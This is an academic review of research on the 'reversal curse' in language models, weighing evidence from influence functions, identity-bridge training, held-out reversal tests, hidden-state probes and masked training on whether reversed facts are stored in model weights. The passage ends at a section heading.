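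Zhu and colleagues looked for the asymmetry their theory predicts by giving the 24-layer model one name at a time and plotting the logits of the names it might be paired with. The logits of the correct partners were large in every trained direction and close to zero in the 60 untrained ones. They call these logits the model's weights, which is accurate for the bilinear model, where each logit is an entry in the weight matrix. In the 24-layer model, however, a logit is an output that depends on all the layers. The plot therefore confirms that reverse queries fail, which both accounts predict.

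In a related experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained models on chains of two facts, "A → B" and "B → C", and tested whether they could go directly from A to C. With unrelated tokens, the models failed on chains whose direct link they had not seen, as a theorem for the one-layer model predicts. But when every name consisted of a shared letter and a number that identified the chain, so that A7 went with B7 and C7, the models got the unseen links right. A model trained by gradient descent can therefore learn a fact that no text stated if its representations of the facts overlap.

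### Influence in large pretrained models

All these models were small or trained on artificial sentences. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) examined pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how adding a particular text to the training data would change the weights, and how much that change would raise the probability of a particular answer. It can therefore estimate the effect of a reversed sentence without retraining the model.

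They noticed the effect of word order when they looked for the texts that most influenced the completion of "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington". The most influential texts consistently contained both the office and the name, with the office first. To test this, they wrote sentences about invented things, such as the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with the answer "Zorald Pfaff". Training sentences had a strong influence when they put the office before the name, even if the wording was different, and much less influence when they put the name first.

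The name-first sentence's remaining influence came from making the string "Zorald Pfaff" more likely in general, without linking it even weakly to the presidency of Astrobia. When Grosse and colleagues deleted the office from that sentence, its influence stayed the same. They found the same pattern with an invented substance and its ingredients.

Translation showed a similar effect. For a prompt that asked for a Mandarin translation of an English text, the most influential training texts had the English first. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the order of the two languages cut the influence by at least a factor of ten. In one example, the score fell from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so pairing it with the English added very little after the swap.

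Grosse and colleagues hypothesize that the reason is the order of the layers, though they didn't test this. A transformer starts processing the tokens it has already read in its lower layers and works out the next token in its upper layers. Training on "George Washington was the first President" would then change how the lower layers represent Washington and how the upper layers predict the presidency. The reverse query needs the lower layers to represent the presidency and the upper layers to predict Washington. As long as different layers don't share weights, an update to one doesn't carry over to the other. This is the two-entry explanation again, with the entries in different layers.

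Influence functions address storage more directly than testing a model's answers does, because they estimate the change in the weights themselves. But the estimate covers only the multilayer perceptron layers, and it describes the effect of a small change around the weights of an already trained model. Grosse and colleagues warn that it could miss larger reorganisations during training, through which a model might learn to generalise across word orders. It also measures each weight change by its effect on an ordinary query, so it can't detect a reversed association that such a query leaves inactive.

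### Adding "A is A"

If the reversed association is missing because no training step changes its entry, different training texts might fill that entry without stating the reversed fact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* that this can happen with identity bridges, which are statements that something is itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". The idea comes from work on questions that combine two facts, including *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025). In a simplified model of such questions, *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that identity statements align the representations of linked items, and that the model can't combine the two facts without these statements.

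Ma and colleagues analyse a one-layer transformer that learns a set of husbands and wives. Their first theorem shows that if the model is trained only on forward facts ("Alice's husband is Bob"), it gives every candidate wife exactly the same logit when it receives Bob and the relation "wife". Their other theorem shows that if the training data also includes identity statements about all the husbands and wives, the model gives Alice a higher logit than any other name, although the data never includes "Bob's wife is Alice".

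The difference comes from a bias built into gradient descent. Many matrices fit the training data equally well, and for this model, long training tends towards one with a small nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size that tends to be lower when its rows resemble one another. We can illustrate this with a single couple, ignoring the entries that involve relations or other couples. The matrix then has four entries: Alice to Alice, Alice to Bob, Bob to Bob and Bob to Alice. Suppose the entries needed to fit the training data are 1 and the others are 0, except for Bob to Alice, whose value we can choose.

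| Training data | Nuclear norm if "Bob to Alice" is 0 | Nuclear norm if "Bob to Alice" is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward fact only | 1 | 2 |
| Forward fact and identity statements | 2.24 | 2 |

With the forward fact alone, filling the reversed entry increases the matrix's norm, so training leaves it empty. With the identity statements added, three of the four entries are already 1. Filling the last one makes the two rows identical and reduces the norm, so training stores the reversed association. The full proof covers all the couples at once and shows that the reversed entry is still positive.

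These theorems also have strong assumptions. Ma and colleagues fix the attention so the model always gives equal weight to the name and the relation. Each name has its own vector, which doesn't overlap with the others. They set the vector for "wife" to be the opposite of the vector for "husband", and the vector for the identity relation to zero, so the model doesn't have to learn that the relations are inverses. They also assume that the minimization problem has a single best solution, and their result describes only the limit that training approaches.

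Under those assumptions, the two theorems support the view that forward-only training leaves the reversed association out of the weights. Even a model with the inverse relation built in doesn't store the reversed association from the forward facts alone. But a model trained on left-to-right prediction can store it if other training texts make that the simplest way to fit the data.

### How good is the 50% result?

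Ma and colleagues also tried the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a pretrained model with about a billion parameters. They matched real first names at random to make 100 couples, and did the same for parents and children. The model answered almost none of the reverse questions correctly with forward facts alone, but about half with the bridge, over three runs. The questions came without answer options, so the score measures recall. Guessing among 100 possible wives would score about 1%.

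The model learned a shortcut, but this doesn't explain its score. It copied the name after "wife of", answering that the wife of Bob is Bob, which is wrong on every reverse question and so can only lower the score. Within a few training steps, the model gave this kind of answer nearly every time. The share then fell to about 10% before slowly rising again. Ma and colleagues think competition from this shortcut is part of why the model stayed so far below 100%.

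The wording of the bridge is more suspect. Plain statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work on Llama at all, but "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" did when combined with "The name of Alice's husband is Bob" and "The name of Bob is Bob". The two versions are interchangeable in the theory, but as training text the successful one differs in that it uses the word "wife", gives Alice as the answer, and has "Alice's husband" in place of Bob. If the model has learned to represent "Alice's husband" much as it represents Bob, then training on this sentence comes close to training on "The wife of Bob is Alice". The training data contains more of the reversed fact than "A is A" suggests, though it never states that fact explicitly.

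This also makes it less likely that the model only needed training on identity statements such as "Alice is Alice." *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* suggests that pretraining may already build identity bridges implicitly. If so, those bridges weren't enough to produce the reversed facts in Llama, which failed both with the forward facts alone and with the plain identity statements added.

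The result also depended on the details of training. Accuracy was highest when the data repeated each forward fact six times. It was close to 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers, about 50% for ordinary two-token names, and 10% for three-token names. It also varied with weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks the weights, from 12% at 0.15 to 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. This fits the theory, which attributes the result to the pressure towards a small matrix. But Ma and colleagues searched for the best settings and don't report using a separate set of facts to choose them, so 50% may be a little optimistic. The test questions also followed the same template as the training data, so it isn't clear how well the model would do with other wordings.

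These results don't show that the model had already stored a reversed association from the forward facts and that the bridge made it accessible. Ma and colleagues deliberately kept all the statements about a couple in the same batch, so the model learned the forward fact and the bridge together. Training on this mixture could have created the association from nothing, and in their theory it does. To test whether the bridge can help with retrieval, someone would have to train a model on the forward facts first, confirm that it fails on reverse queries, and only then add the identity statements. Even that test would be ambiguous if the added statements were about the same couples, because training on "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" could itself create the reversed association. A rise in accuracy would be better evidence for blocked retrieval if the added statements mentioned only other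 people.

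## Does practice with other reversals make an untrained one retrievable?

A held-out reversal test trains a model on reversals of some facts, then tests it on reversals of others. Because the training doesn't include the tested reversals, it can only teach the model how to answer this kind of question.

If training on "A is B" also stores a path from B to A, but the model has never learned to use such paths, then practice on thousands of reverse questions about other people should teach it to use them, even for people it hasn't practised with. If training stores no such path, the model can still learn the practice answers, but only by storing them one at a time, which won't help it answer who composed *Abyssal Melodies*.

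This reasoning requires arbitrary pairings, such as those involving an invented composer's name, so that nothing else the model has learned helps it find the answer. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 2,200 short articles they wrote about 110 categories of animals and objects, based on real ones but with invented words. The model did better than chance on reversed facts, probably because other facts helped. If the training texts say that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, a model can connect eagles with birds without reversing anything.

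### A test with 100,000 biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name and gave six details: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They chose the details at random, except for the place of work, which depended on the employer. They trained small models on everyone's biographies and on reverse questions about half the people, then asked the models the same kinds of questions about the other half.

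Some of the ten kinds of question gave only a birth date, which often fits more than one person. The easiest kind gave all six details and asked only for a first name. With 400 possible first names, a random guess would be right 0.25% of the time. Even on this kind of question, accuracy on the held-out half was close to zero.

Allen-Zhu and Li tried two training schedules. In one, the models read all the biographies before practising the reverse questions, so the practice could only help them use what they had already stored. In the other, the biographies and practice questions were mixed from the start, so the models could learn that facts are reversible while they were still learning the facts, and perhaps store new ones in both directions. Neither schedule worked, even with five differently worded biographies per person that put the name at the start of every sentence, or with five million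 people and models 5.5 times as large.

This failure is informative because practice with some people often helps with others. In earlier work with the same biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models to answer forward questions about half the people, such as where someone was born. The models then correctly answered more than 96% of such questions about the other half, as long as pretraining had included several rewordings of each biography. Practice can also teach a model a new use for a stored fact. After training on 50,000 people, one model could correctly tell whether other people were born in an even-numbered month 95.3% of the time, without first writing down the month.

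In the most informative comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li moved the name in the biographies to the second sentence, the third or the end, so that some of the details came before it. Accuracy on the held-out people improved. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that these are no longer reverse queries, because the training text now goes from the detail to the name. But the result shows that practice works when the weights contain an association from detail to name. If the original biographies had left a similar association, the same practice should have revealed it.

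This is strong but not conclusive evidence for the absence account, because practice can also fail to give a model access to something it has certainly stored. Some of the models could state a person's full birth date but did poorly when asked for the year alone, even after practice with other people's birth years. In training, the year always came after the month and day, and the models needed to write those first. A defender of blocked retrieval could argue that reversed facts are stored in some equally awkward way, but would have to name a cue that retrieves them, as the month and day do for the year.

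Ma and colleagues got Llama to answer about half of their reverse queries by adding identity statements, none of which explicitly stated a reversed fact. Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier conclusion that generative language models can't search their knowledge in reverse unless the training data already has the reversed order is therefore too broad.

Allen-Zhu and Li also describe a way around the problem. In 2023, GPT-4 could often find the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one, and recalling the verse with that number. This works because Bible texts print the number sometimes before the verse and sometimes after it, so a model can learn to recall either one from the other. Novels don't number their sentences, and GPT-4 gave the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time but the previous sentence only 0.8% of the time.

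Two other studies found similar results. Coda-Forno and colleagues also got close to zero with ordinary next-token training on 39,800 sequences. In *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, He, Wang and Wang (2024) trained four models on real facts, using 46 million entries from Wikidata, a public database. They tested the models on 1,050 facts whose inverses were not in the training data. As training went on, the models recalled more of these facts forwards but improved little in reverse. This is weaker evidence about practice with other reversals, because He and colleagues don't say how many other facts the data contained in both directions.

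### When practice teaches the wrong lesson

Lampinen and colleagues also repeated the test with Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, again using Gemini 1.5 Flash. The celebrities presented in both orders served as practice. For the test, the researchers gave the model a description of someone from the name-first set and compared the probability it assigned to the right name with the probabilities it assigned to three wrong ones.

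Random guessing would pick the right name 25% of the time. Gemini's accuracy was near that level before fine-tuning and close to zero afterwards. The fine-tuned model always chose names that had followed a description in training. The practice had taught it which names come after descriptions, and the correct names in the test were not among them.

A score below chance therefore doesn't show that the weights held no reversed association, because the preference for practised names could have hidden a weak one. A better test would compare the right name only with other names from the name-first set, since the model had practised none of them. Allen-Zhu and Li's easiest question largely avoids this problem because both halves of their population drew on the same 400 first names.

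### Putting the training text back in the prompt

When Lampinen and colleagues put the entire celebrity dataset in Gemini's prompt instead of fine-tuning on it, the model reversed the facts almost perfectly. It did much worse when they replaced the names with nonsense words, so having a fact in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model can reverse it. But the near-perfect score with ordinary names shows that Gemini understood the questions.

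*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) treats the reversal curse as one case of a more general failure of latent learning. Latent learning means picking up information that is irrelevant to the current task but may be useful later. The term comes from experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water they passed. When researchers put them back in the maze hungry or thirsty, they ran to the right places, so they must have stored the locations while exploring. Tulving and Pearlstone relied on the same reasoning in their memory experiment.

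Lampinen and colleagues argue that language models mostly lack this ability. Suppose a model trains on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" together with the question "Whom did Plato teach?", and has learned from other examples to answer questions about who taught someone. It could answer "Who taught Aristotle?" if the sentence were in its prompt, but they claim that training on the sentence generally won't store that answer. This is the absence account, extended from reversals to any task that differs enough from the one in training.

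Researchers tested a remedy by giving a model an oracle retrieval system, which always puts the relevant training text in the prompt. With this system available during both training and testing, the model improved on many of the tasks it had failed to learn from ordinary training. To learn how to use the retrieved text, it also needed training examples in which one part of a text helps to predict another.

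The oracle retrieves text that contains the answer, so it doesn't show that the reversed fact was in the weights. By Tulving and Pearlstone's standard, a cue has to bring out the answer without supplying it. The experiment doesn't rule out blocked retrieval either, because a model that had stored the reversed fact but couldn't retrieve it would benefit from the oracle in the same way.

In their earlier paper, Lampinen and colleagues instead describe the reversed facts as "hidden within the data" and say that training on written-out inferences makes them more accessible. The training data does hold the reversed facts in this sense, since anyone can work them out from the texts, but it doesn't follow that the weights of a model trained on those texts contain them.

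### Learning that husbands have wives

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* tests whether practice can teach a model that two relations are inverses. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on short paragraphs about groups of three invented people. In each group, two people had an inverse relation, such as husband and wife, and two had a symmetric one, such as friendship. The text stated each relation in both directions for the practice groups, but in only one direction for 500 test groups. The researchers varied the number of practice groups, up to 200,000, and fine-tuned the models only on questions about those groups.

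Suppose that the text about a test group says "Gregory is the husband of Noah". (The names are random, so they are no guide to who is the husband.) The models then faced three kinds of question:

| Question | Answer | Direction | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the wife of Gregory? | Noah | Forward | Above 95% at best |
| Who is the husband of Noah? | Gregory | Reverse | About 50% at best |
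| Noah is the wife of whom? | Gregory | Reverse | Far below the forward questions |

Practice did help in the first result. The text never said that Noah was anyone's wife, so the model must have learned from other couples that a husband's partner is a wife. But the question names Gregory and the answer is Noah, the same order as in the training sentence, so the model learned to swap the relation but not to go from the second name to the first.

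The 50% figure is weak evidence that the model had learned who Noah's husband was. Each paragraph named three people, and the researchers shuffled its sentences, so Noah's name often came before Gregory's (for example, when the sentence about Noah's job came first). A model that had learned only that the three names belong together could choose at random between the other two people and be right half the time.

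With more practice, the models did learn to invert a relation stated in the prompt. The researchers gave them sentences about people who hadn't appeared in training, such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of", and checked whether they continued with A. For inverse relations, accuracy was near zero with 2,000 practice groups, 18% with 5,000 and 95% with 10,000. When the researchers phrased the same problem as a question, the improvement came only above 20,000 groups. A pretrained GPT-2 model also improved abruptly, from 38% with 30,000 groups to 99% with 50,000. The researchers acknowledge that models may solve some of these problems by shallow matching. With only two names in the prompt, a model can often succeed by choosing the one that wasn't mentioned last.

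Reversal from memory didn't emerge along with this ability. Accuracy on the forward questions about the test groups fell as the practice data grew, dropping below 5% with 200,000 groups, probably because models of a fixed size had too many names to memorise. Deeper models did better. Accuracy on the reverse questions stayed far below accuracy on the forward ones.

The researchers blame word order rather than a poor grasp of inverse relations. Their best argument uses symmetric relations. If Gregory is Noah's friend, then Noah is Gregory's friend, so there is no inverse relation to learn. The models still had about as much trouble reversing friendships as marriages, which is good evidence that not knowing the inverse relation isn't the main problem.

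They also claim that the problem lies in left-to-right decoding (the way a model generates its answer), but their evidence doesn't establish this, since the order of the training text could equally affect what the model stores. They report that the gap disappears for people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders. But both versions of the job question gave the person and asked for the job, differing only in wording, so this doesn't compare a forward query with a reverse one.

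### What a success would show

None of these experiments produced a clear success with arbitrary pairings. If one did, its interpretation would depend on when the practice took place.

In mixed training, practice with other reversals could change how the model stores new facts. After the model has trained on thousands of couples stated in both directions, an update on a new forward fact might also strengthen the reverse path. The reversed association would then be in the weights, but only because the model had learned from practice to store it. Retrieving it wouldn't show that a model without such practice, like the GPT-3 models of Berglund and colleagues, also stores reversed associations.

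If the model learned the forward facts first and practised other reversals afterwards, the practice couldn't have influenced how it stored those facts. If it could then answer the untrained reversals, forward training must have left something in the weights that the practice could use. That would be better evidence for blocked retrieval, but the practice might instead have built a new mechanism that compares B with all the stored forward facts at once, creating the reversed association from the forward one.

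Teaching a model one set of forward facts before the practice and another set after it could separate some of these possibilities. If the model could reverse only the later facts, the practice probably changed how it stores them. If it could reverse both sets, the practice gave it a way to use the facts it already had. In that case, success after a few dozen practice examples would suggest that the model already had a mechanism for retrieving them in reverse, since so little training is unlikely to build a general one. If success took tens of thousands of examples, as learning to invert a question in the prompt did in the 2026 study, the practice could well have built the mechanism.

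## What do probes of hidden states show?

Probes read a model's hidden states without changing its weights. They therefore avoid the main problem with further training, which can create the association that researchers hoped to find.

### What a probe can establish

Suppose a model has trained on 1,000 sentences that randomly pair invented names with invented titles, always with the name first. A researcher then gives the model each title alone and records the hidden state at the end of the title. She fits a map from these states to the names on 800 of the pairs and tests it on the other 200. Because the pairings are random, the first 800 give no information about the other 200. If the map picks the right name out of 200 much more than 0.5% of the time, it must be using a link that the model stored in training.

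A perfect score on the 800 pairs used for fitting would not show that the model had learned the facts. If each hidden state has 896 numbers, as in one of the models below, a linear map can match 800 states to any names, as long as no state is a weighted sum of the others. This is true even if the network was never trained on the sentences.

The probe has to predict a vector, because if it had a separate output for each name, it would never learn to use the outputs for the 200 test names. The researcher then looks for the name whose vector is closest. If the name vectors come from the trained model, they may already contain the forward fact, as Berglund and colleagues suggested. A probe could then find the right name by matching the title to traces of it in the name's vector. This would be inversion by search, with the researcher supplying the candidates, and it wouldn't require a reversed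 association. Taking the vectors from the model before it learned the facts would avoid the problem.

A failed probe is harder to interpret because it rules out only the kind of map the researcher tried, at the layer and position she tested.

### A matrix that works in both directions

In the four-token example, transposing the matrix would have turned the forward facts into reversed ones. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for matrices with this property in the hidden states of 12-layer models (*Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*).

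The training text described 1,000 invented families of ten people, using facts such as "Emily Scott Wall husband Curtis Scott Wall". It gave all 36 facts about each of the first 500 families. For the other 500, it listed each parent's sons and daughters but never said who anyone's father or mother was. These missing facts served as a held-out reversal test, because a model had to turn "Emily's son is Jacob" into "Jacob's mother is Emily" using what it had learned from the first 500 families.

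Kim and colleagues trained 27 models, varying the weight decay and the random starting point. All the models reproduced the training facts perfectly. Every model with a weight decay below 1.0 did poorly on the missing parents. Some models with higher weight decay also did poorly, but others got nearly all of the missing parents right.

This is a clearer success than practice produced in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. Kim and colleagues shuffled the sentences about each family, so a model could learn which people belong together without reversing anything. But that would only narrow the answer to three mothers or three fathers, and a guess among three would be right 33% of the time. For closer study, they picked one model that scored below 40% on the missing parents and another that scored above 98%.

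Their main probe is bilinear, which means that it uses a matrix to compare two hidden states:

score(s, o) = sᵀ M o

Here s and o are the model's hidden states for two people, and M is a matrix for one relation, such as "husband". A high score for "husband" means the probe predicts that the second person is the first's husband. Kim and colleagues fitted each matrix on 125 families and tested it on 125 others.

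| Test | Model that infers the missing parents | Model that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Training facts | 100% | 100% |
| Missing parents | Above 98% | Below 40% |
| Bilinear probe at its best layer | Above 95% | Low, often near one third |
| Transposed matrix used for the inverse relation | High | Low |
| Direct effect of editing a "husband" fact | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
| Spread of the edit to related facts | Strong | Almost none |

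A probe that recognised the family name and then guessed would score one third. In the successful model, the bilinear probe worked best in the middle layers. Averaged over the relations, two simpler probes, a one-way linear map and a fixed offset between the two people's vectors, did no better than guessing in those layers. In a few of the models that failed on the missing parents, the one-way linear map worked well for some relations, as we would expect if those models had stored the facts in one direction at a time.

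In the transpose test, the researchers swapped the rows and columns of the matrix for "husband" and used it to find wives. This worked in the successful model, but the result is not fully independent of the first one. Because the method gives each person one vector, the transposed matrix gives a pair the same score as the original matrix gives that pair in reverse order. The first result showed that the right husband scores higher than other men for a given wife, and the transpose test adds only that the right wife scores higher than other women for a given husband.

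The probe results don't show whether forward training stores reversed facts. All 250 families used for probing came from the first 500, for which the training text stated every relation in both directions. The probe also received the hidden states of both people, so it didn't test whether one person could be retrieved from the other.

The low scores show why failed probes are hard to interpret. The models with the reversal curse answered questions about these families perfectly in both directions, so the facts were certainly in their weights, yet the bilinear probe mostly missed them. If the facts had been stated in only one direction, the same low scores would have looked like strong evidence that the reversed facts were missing from the weights.

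The editing experiment is more informative. Kim and colleagues changed one fact at a time by fine-tuning part of a single layer, for example giving Emily a different husband. They then checked whether related answers changed too, such as whether the new husband's wife was now Emily. These answers usually changed in models without the curse but almost never in models with it. Before the edit, the models with the curse could name the wife of every husband in these families, so the failure can't come from a general inability to answer such questions. The absence account explains it well, since the edit changed the path from wife to husband and left the path from husband to wife unchanged. A defender of blocked retrieval could reply that the edit stored the new reversed association, but that the old one was stronger.

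### One fact, two entries

If masked training reduces the reversal curse only because it sometimes makes the model predict A from B, it should not help when it never masks A. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested this.

Masked training took two forms. One was the standard kind, for models that read the text on both sides of a blank. The other, for left-to-right models, put a copy of the sentence with blanks before the complete sentence, which the model had to predict. If the copy reads "[blank] is B", the model has already seen B when it has to produce A. Both forms were tested on held-out reversals, as was ordinary next-token prediction.

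| Test facts | Standard masked training | Left-to-right with a masked copy | Either method, never hiding A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token synthetic facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column confirms the prediction. In those runs, the models were still trained on sentences containing both A and B, and still had to restore other parts of the sentence, but never had to predict A from B. Hiding A is not always enough, though. On the synthetic facts, standard masked training worked reliably only when it hid both A and B at various times.

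In a further experiment, Coda-Forno and colleagues applied the same treatment to B, training a model on sentences in which B was always visible but never a target. The model got 0% on the *forward* query. It had used B to predict A throughout training but hadn't learned to produce B. This fits the absence account's claim that training builds a path only towards the item that the model has to predict.

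The successful models had learned more than an association between A and B. They produced the first word of a training sentence only when it was correct. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", for example, they never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp".

Coda-Forno and colleagues then asked whether a successful model stores one fact that it can use in both directions, or two separate entries. They recorded the hidden state at the point where the model gives its answer, once for the forward query and once for the reverse query, for 20 facts. The two states were far apart. (The paper is inconsistent about which kind of training groups facts about the same subject more closely.)

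Two states can be far apart and still have a regular relationship. For example, reversing a fact might always shift the state in the same direction. To test for this, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the reverse state from the forward state for each fact, and trained a linear classifier to distinguish these differences from the differences between the states of two separate facts. For the left-to-right models, the classifier couldn't distinguish reversals from changes to an unrelated fact. For the standard masked models, it mostly confused reversals with changes to another fact about the same subject. They conclude that both kinds of model behave as if they had two entries for each fact, but acknowledge that a nonlinear link could exist.

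Masking provides stronger evidence for two entries than the hidden states do. Just before the model answers, its hidden state must contain information about the answer, which is B for a forward query and A for a reverse one. The two states would therefore differ even if the model computed both from one shared entry. The model that Kim and colleagues probed seems to have such a shared structure, since an edit in one direction changed the answer in the other. Both findings could be correct, because the training was different.

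Coda-Forno and colleagues probed only models that masked training had cured of the reversal curse. Two entries in a cured model would mean that the training added the second one, which fits the absence account, but they didn't examine what the models stored before masked training.

### Is an entity the same thing as subject and as object?

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose that transformers represent the same entity differently depending on its role. When Mary Stone is the subject of a sentence, the lower layers build a representation of her from the words of her name. When she is the answer, the upper layers build another one to predict those words. If the model doesn't connect the two, learning that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone doesn't change the representation it builds of her when asked who her husband is. Cognitive scientists call joining scattered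 information about one thing the binding problem. Grosse and colleagues have a similar hypothesis about the order of the layers.

Wang and Sun's evidence comes from changing the model's input and design and seeing when it learns to reverse facts, rather than from comparing the two representations with a probe. They first gave every person a single learned vector instead of a name, and trained ordinary transformers on six pairs of inverse relations. The training data included facts in both directions for one group of entities, but each fact in only one direction for a separate group. They then tested the models on the missing direction.

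The models clearly succeeded on arbitrary pairings, with mean reciprocal ranks from 0.81 to 0.975, depending on the number of layers and of practice entities. This measure averages 1 divided by the position of the right answer in the model's ranking, so always ranking it first gives 1 and always ranking it second gives 0.5. The scores are slightly inflated because Wang and Sun reported each model's best result on the test questions during training, but they are still high given the tens of thousands of possible answers.

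The researchers then gave the entities two-token names, with each token shared by ten entities, much as people share first names and surnames. Accuracy dropped to 0.0%, regardless of the model's depth.

To restore a common representation, they had the model predict the vector that its own lower layers compute when they read the answer's name, instead of the words of the answer. The same layers then represent Mary Stone in both roles. The score was 0.864 with one lower and one upper layer, but only 0.230 with three lower and eighteen upper layers.

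Wang and Sun attribute this decline to a second problem, entanglement. A model computes the vectors for different people with the same weights, so an update meant for one person also affects others. Let **a** and **b** be the vectors of two people in the same training step, and let α and β be the activations in the layer just below that produce them. After a step of size η, the change in **a** is

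Δa = −η ‖α‖² · gₐ − η (α·β) · g_b

Here gₐ and g_b are the gradients of the loss for the two vectors. If α is (1, 1, 0) and β is (0, 1, 1), then ‖α‖² is 2 and α·β is 1, so the update to **a** weights its own gradient twice as heavily as the other person's. Without overlap, the second term would be zero. As the theory predicts, performance fell when more people shared each part of a name. Adding a memory layer that gives each name almost its own set of activations raised performance considerably. The memory layer didn't help ordinary transformers that predict words, so removing entanglement alone isn't enough.

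A shared representation isn't enough for reversal either. In the bilinear model of Zhu and colleagues, every token has the same vector as input and as output, yet forward training leaves the entry for the reversed fact almost unchanged. Coda-Forno and colleagues used three-token synthetic facts with a single token for each entity, and ordinary next-token training still failed to produce reversal. Wang and Sun trained for three million steps, and their models seem to have used one set of vectors for both input and output. Either the long training or the shared vectors could be important, but nobody has tested them separately.

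Binding is therefore better understood as a condition for learning reversal from practice. If a model represents Mary Stone the same way in both roles, it can learn a rule from thousands of other couples that also applies to her. For ordinary models, the hypothesis is a version of the view that the reversed fact is missing from the weights, though the experiments don't check whether these models contain some weaker link.

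### Hidden knowledge in general

People who think retrieval is blocked can also point to evidence that models hold facts they don't express. *Inside-Out* measured how common this is in three models with roughly 8 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. The researchers collected up to a thousand different answers to each question from each model, added the right answer if it was missing, and then compared several ways of scoring the answers.

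They measure knowledge as the share of answer pairs, one right and one wrong, in which the right answer gets the higher score. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating an answer or of replying "True" when asked whether it is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe that reads the hidden state after the model has received the question and a proposed answer.

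One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine. It had two right and four wrong answers, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gemma's probability of generating each answer ranked the right one higher in three pairs, its "True" judgements did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

Across all the questions, the probe outperformed the best external score by an average of 40% in relative terms, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

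These results show that a model's hidden states can contain more about an answer than its output probabilities do, but they don't test reversed facts. The researchers didn't group the questions by the order in which the training text stated the facts, and the probe always read hidden states from text that included the proposed answer. On a reverse question, the probe could therefore succeed because the model had recalled the fact forwards, from the proposed answer A to B, and matched B to the question.

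In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that much of what researchers call hidden knowledge is not very hidden. They gave a small Qwen3 model 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. Half of the conclusions did, but the model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

A linear probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones in 96% of pairs, even for forms of argument that were not in the probe's training data. The model's own output was nearly as informative. The difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked such pairs correctly 89% of the time. The model always answered "yes" because "yes" scored higher than "no" for all 1,200 conclusions. Requiring a larger difference to count an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using the hidden states. In larger models,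 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to about one percentage point.

Villuri and colleagues also had the small model track an ant's moves on a grid and judge a claim about where the ant ended up. On longer paths, neither the probe nor the output scores did much better than chance. This makes it less likely that the probe was solving the problems by itself.

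This criticism applies only partly to *Inside-Out*. A misplaced cut-off can't explain its 40% gap, because its measure depends only on the order of the answers, which a cut-off doesn't change. Villuri and colleagues also raise a more general concern. When they had models write conclusions instead of judging them, ten visible features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states or better. But many of the wrong conclusions were fragments, which is less likely to matter when the choice is between short names. Their study doesn't test reversed facts either, or even facts stored in the weights, because the models reasoned from premises in the prompt.

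It does suggest checking the output probabilities before claiming that something lies deeper. For the reversal curse, Berglund and colleagues had already done this. They compared the probabilities of the right name and random names, and found not even a weak preference for the right one. Any reversed association in those models would have to be the kind that only internal access can reveal, and that kind made up a small part of the total in the logic experiments.

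### Models that still have the curse

None of these studies found a reversed association in a model that still failed on reverse queries. But they don't show that the association is absent, because none of them gave such a model B alone, trained a probe to name A, and tested the probe on facts outside its training data. Zhu and colleagues came closest by plotting results for a 24-layer model that still had the reversal curse, but they plotted only the output logits. The two lines of theory that describe the weights, by Zhu and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues, both predict that a probe would find almost nothing, but only for models with one layer or one matrix.

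The missing experiment would take fairly little compute. Researchers could train a model on several thousand random pairs in one order, confirm that it fails on reverse queries, and fit probes to read A from the hidden states for B at every layer. They would need to run the same probes on a copy of the model that had never seen the pairs, to check that the names and titles contain no accidental clues. They would also need to show that the same kind of probe can read B from the hidden states for A, where the model certainly has a link. If the probe could read the forward facts but not the reversed ones, that failure would be much stronger evidence than the bilinear probe's low scores.

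## Why can models recognise reversed answers they cannot produce?

A model that almost never answers a reverse query correctly unaided can often pick the right answer from a list. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned a model on invented facts that put the name first, then gave it the descriptions and asked for the names. It scored 2.7% on open questions but chose the right name from four options 78.3% of the time. If a person did this, we would assume they had stored the name but couldn't retrieve it.

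### Four options instead of none

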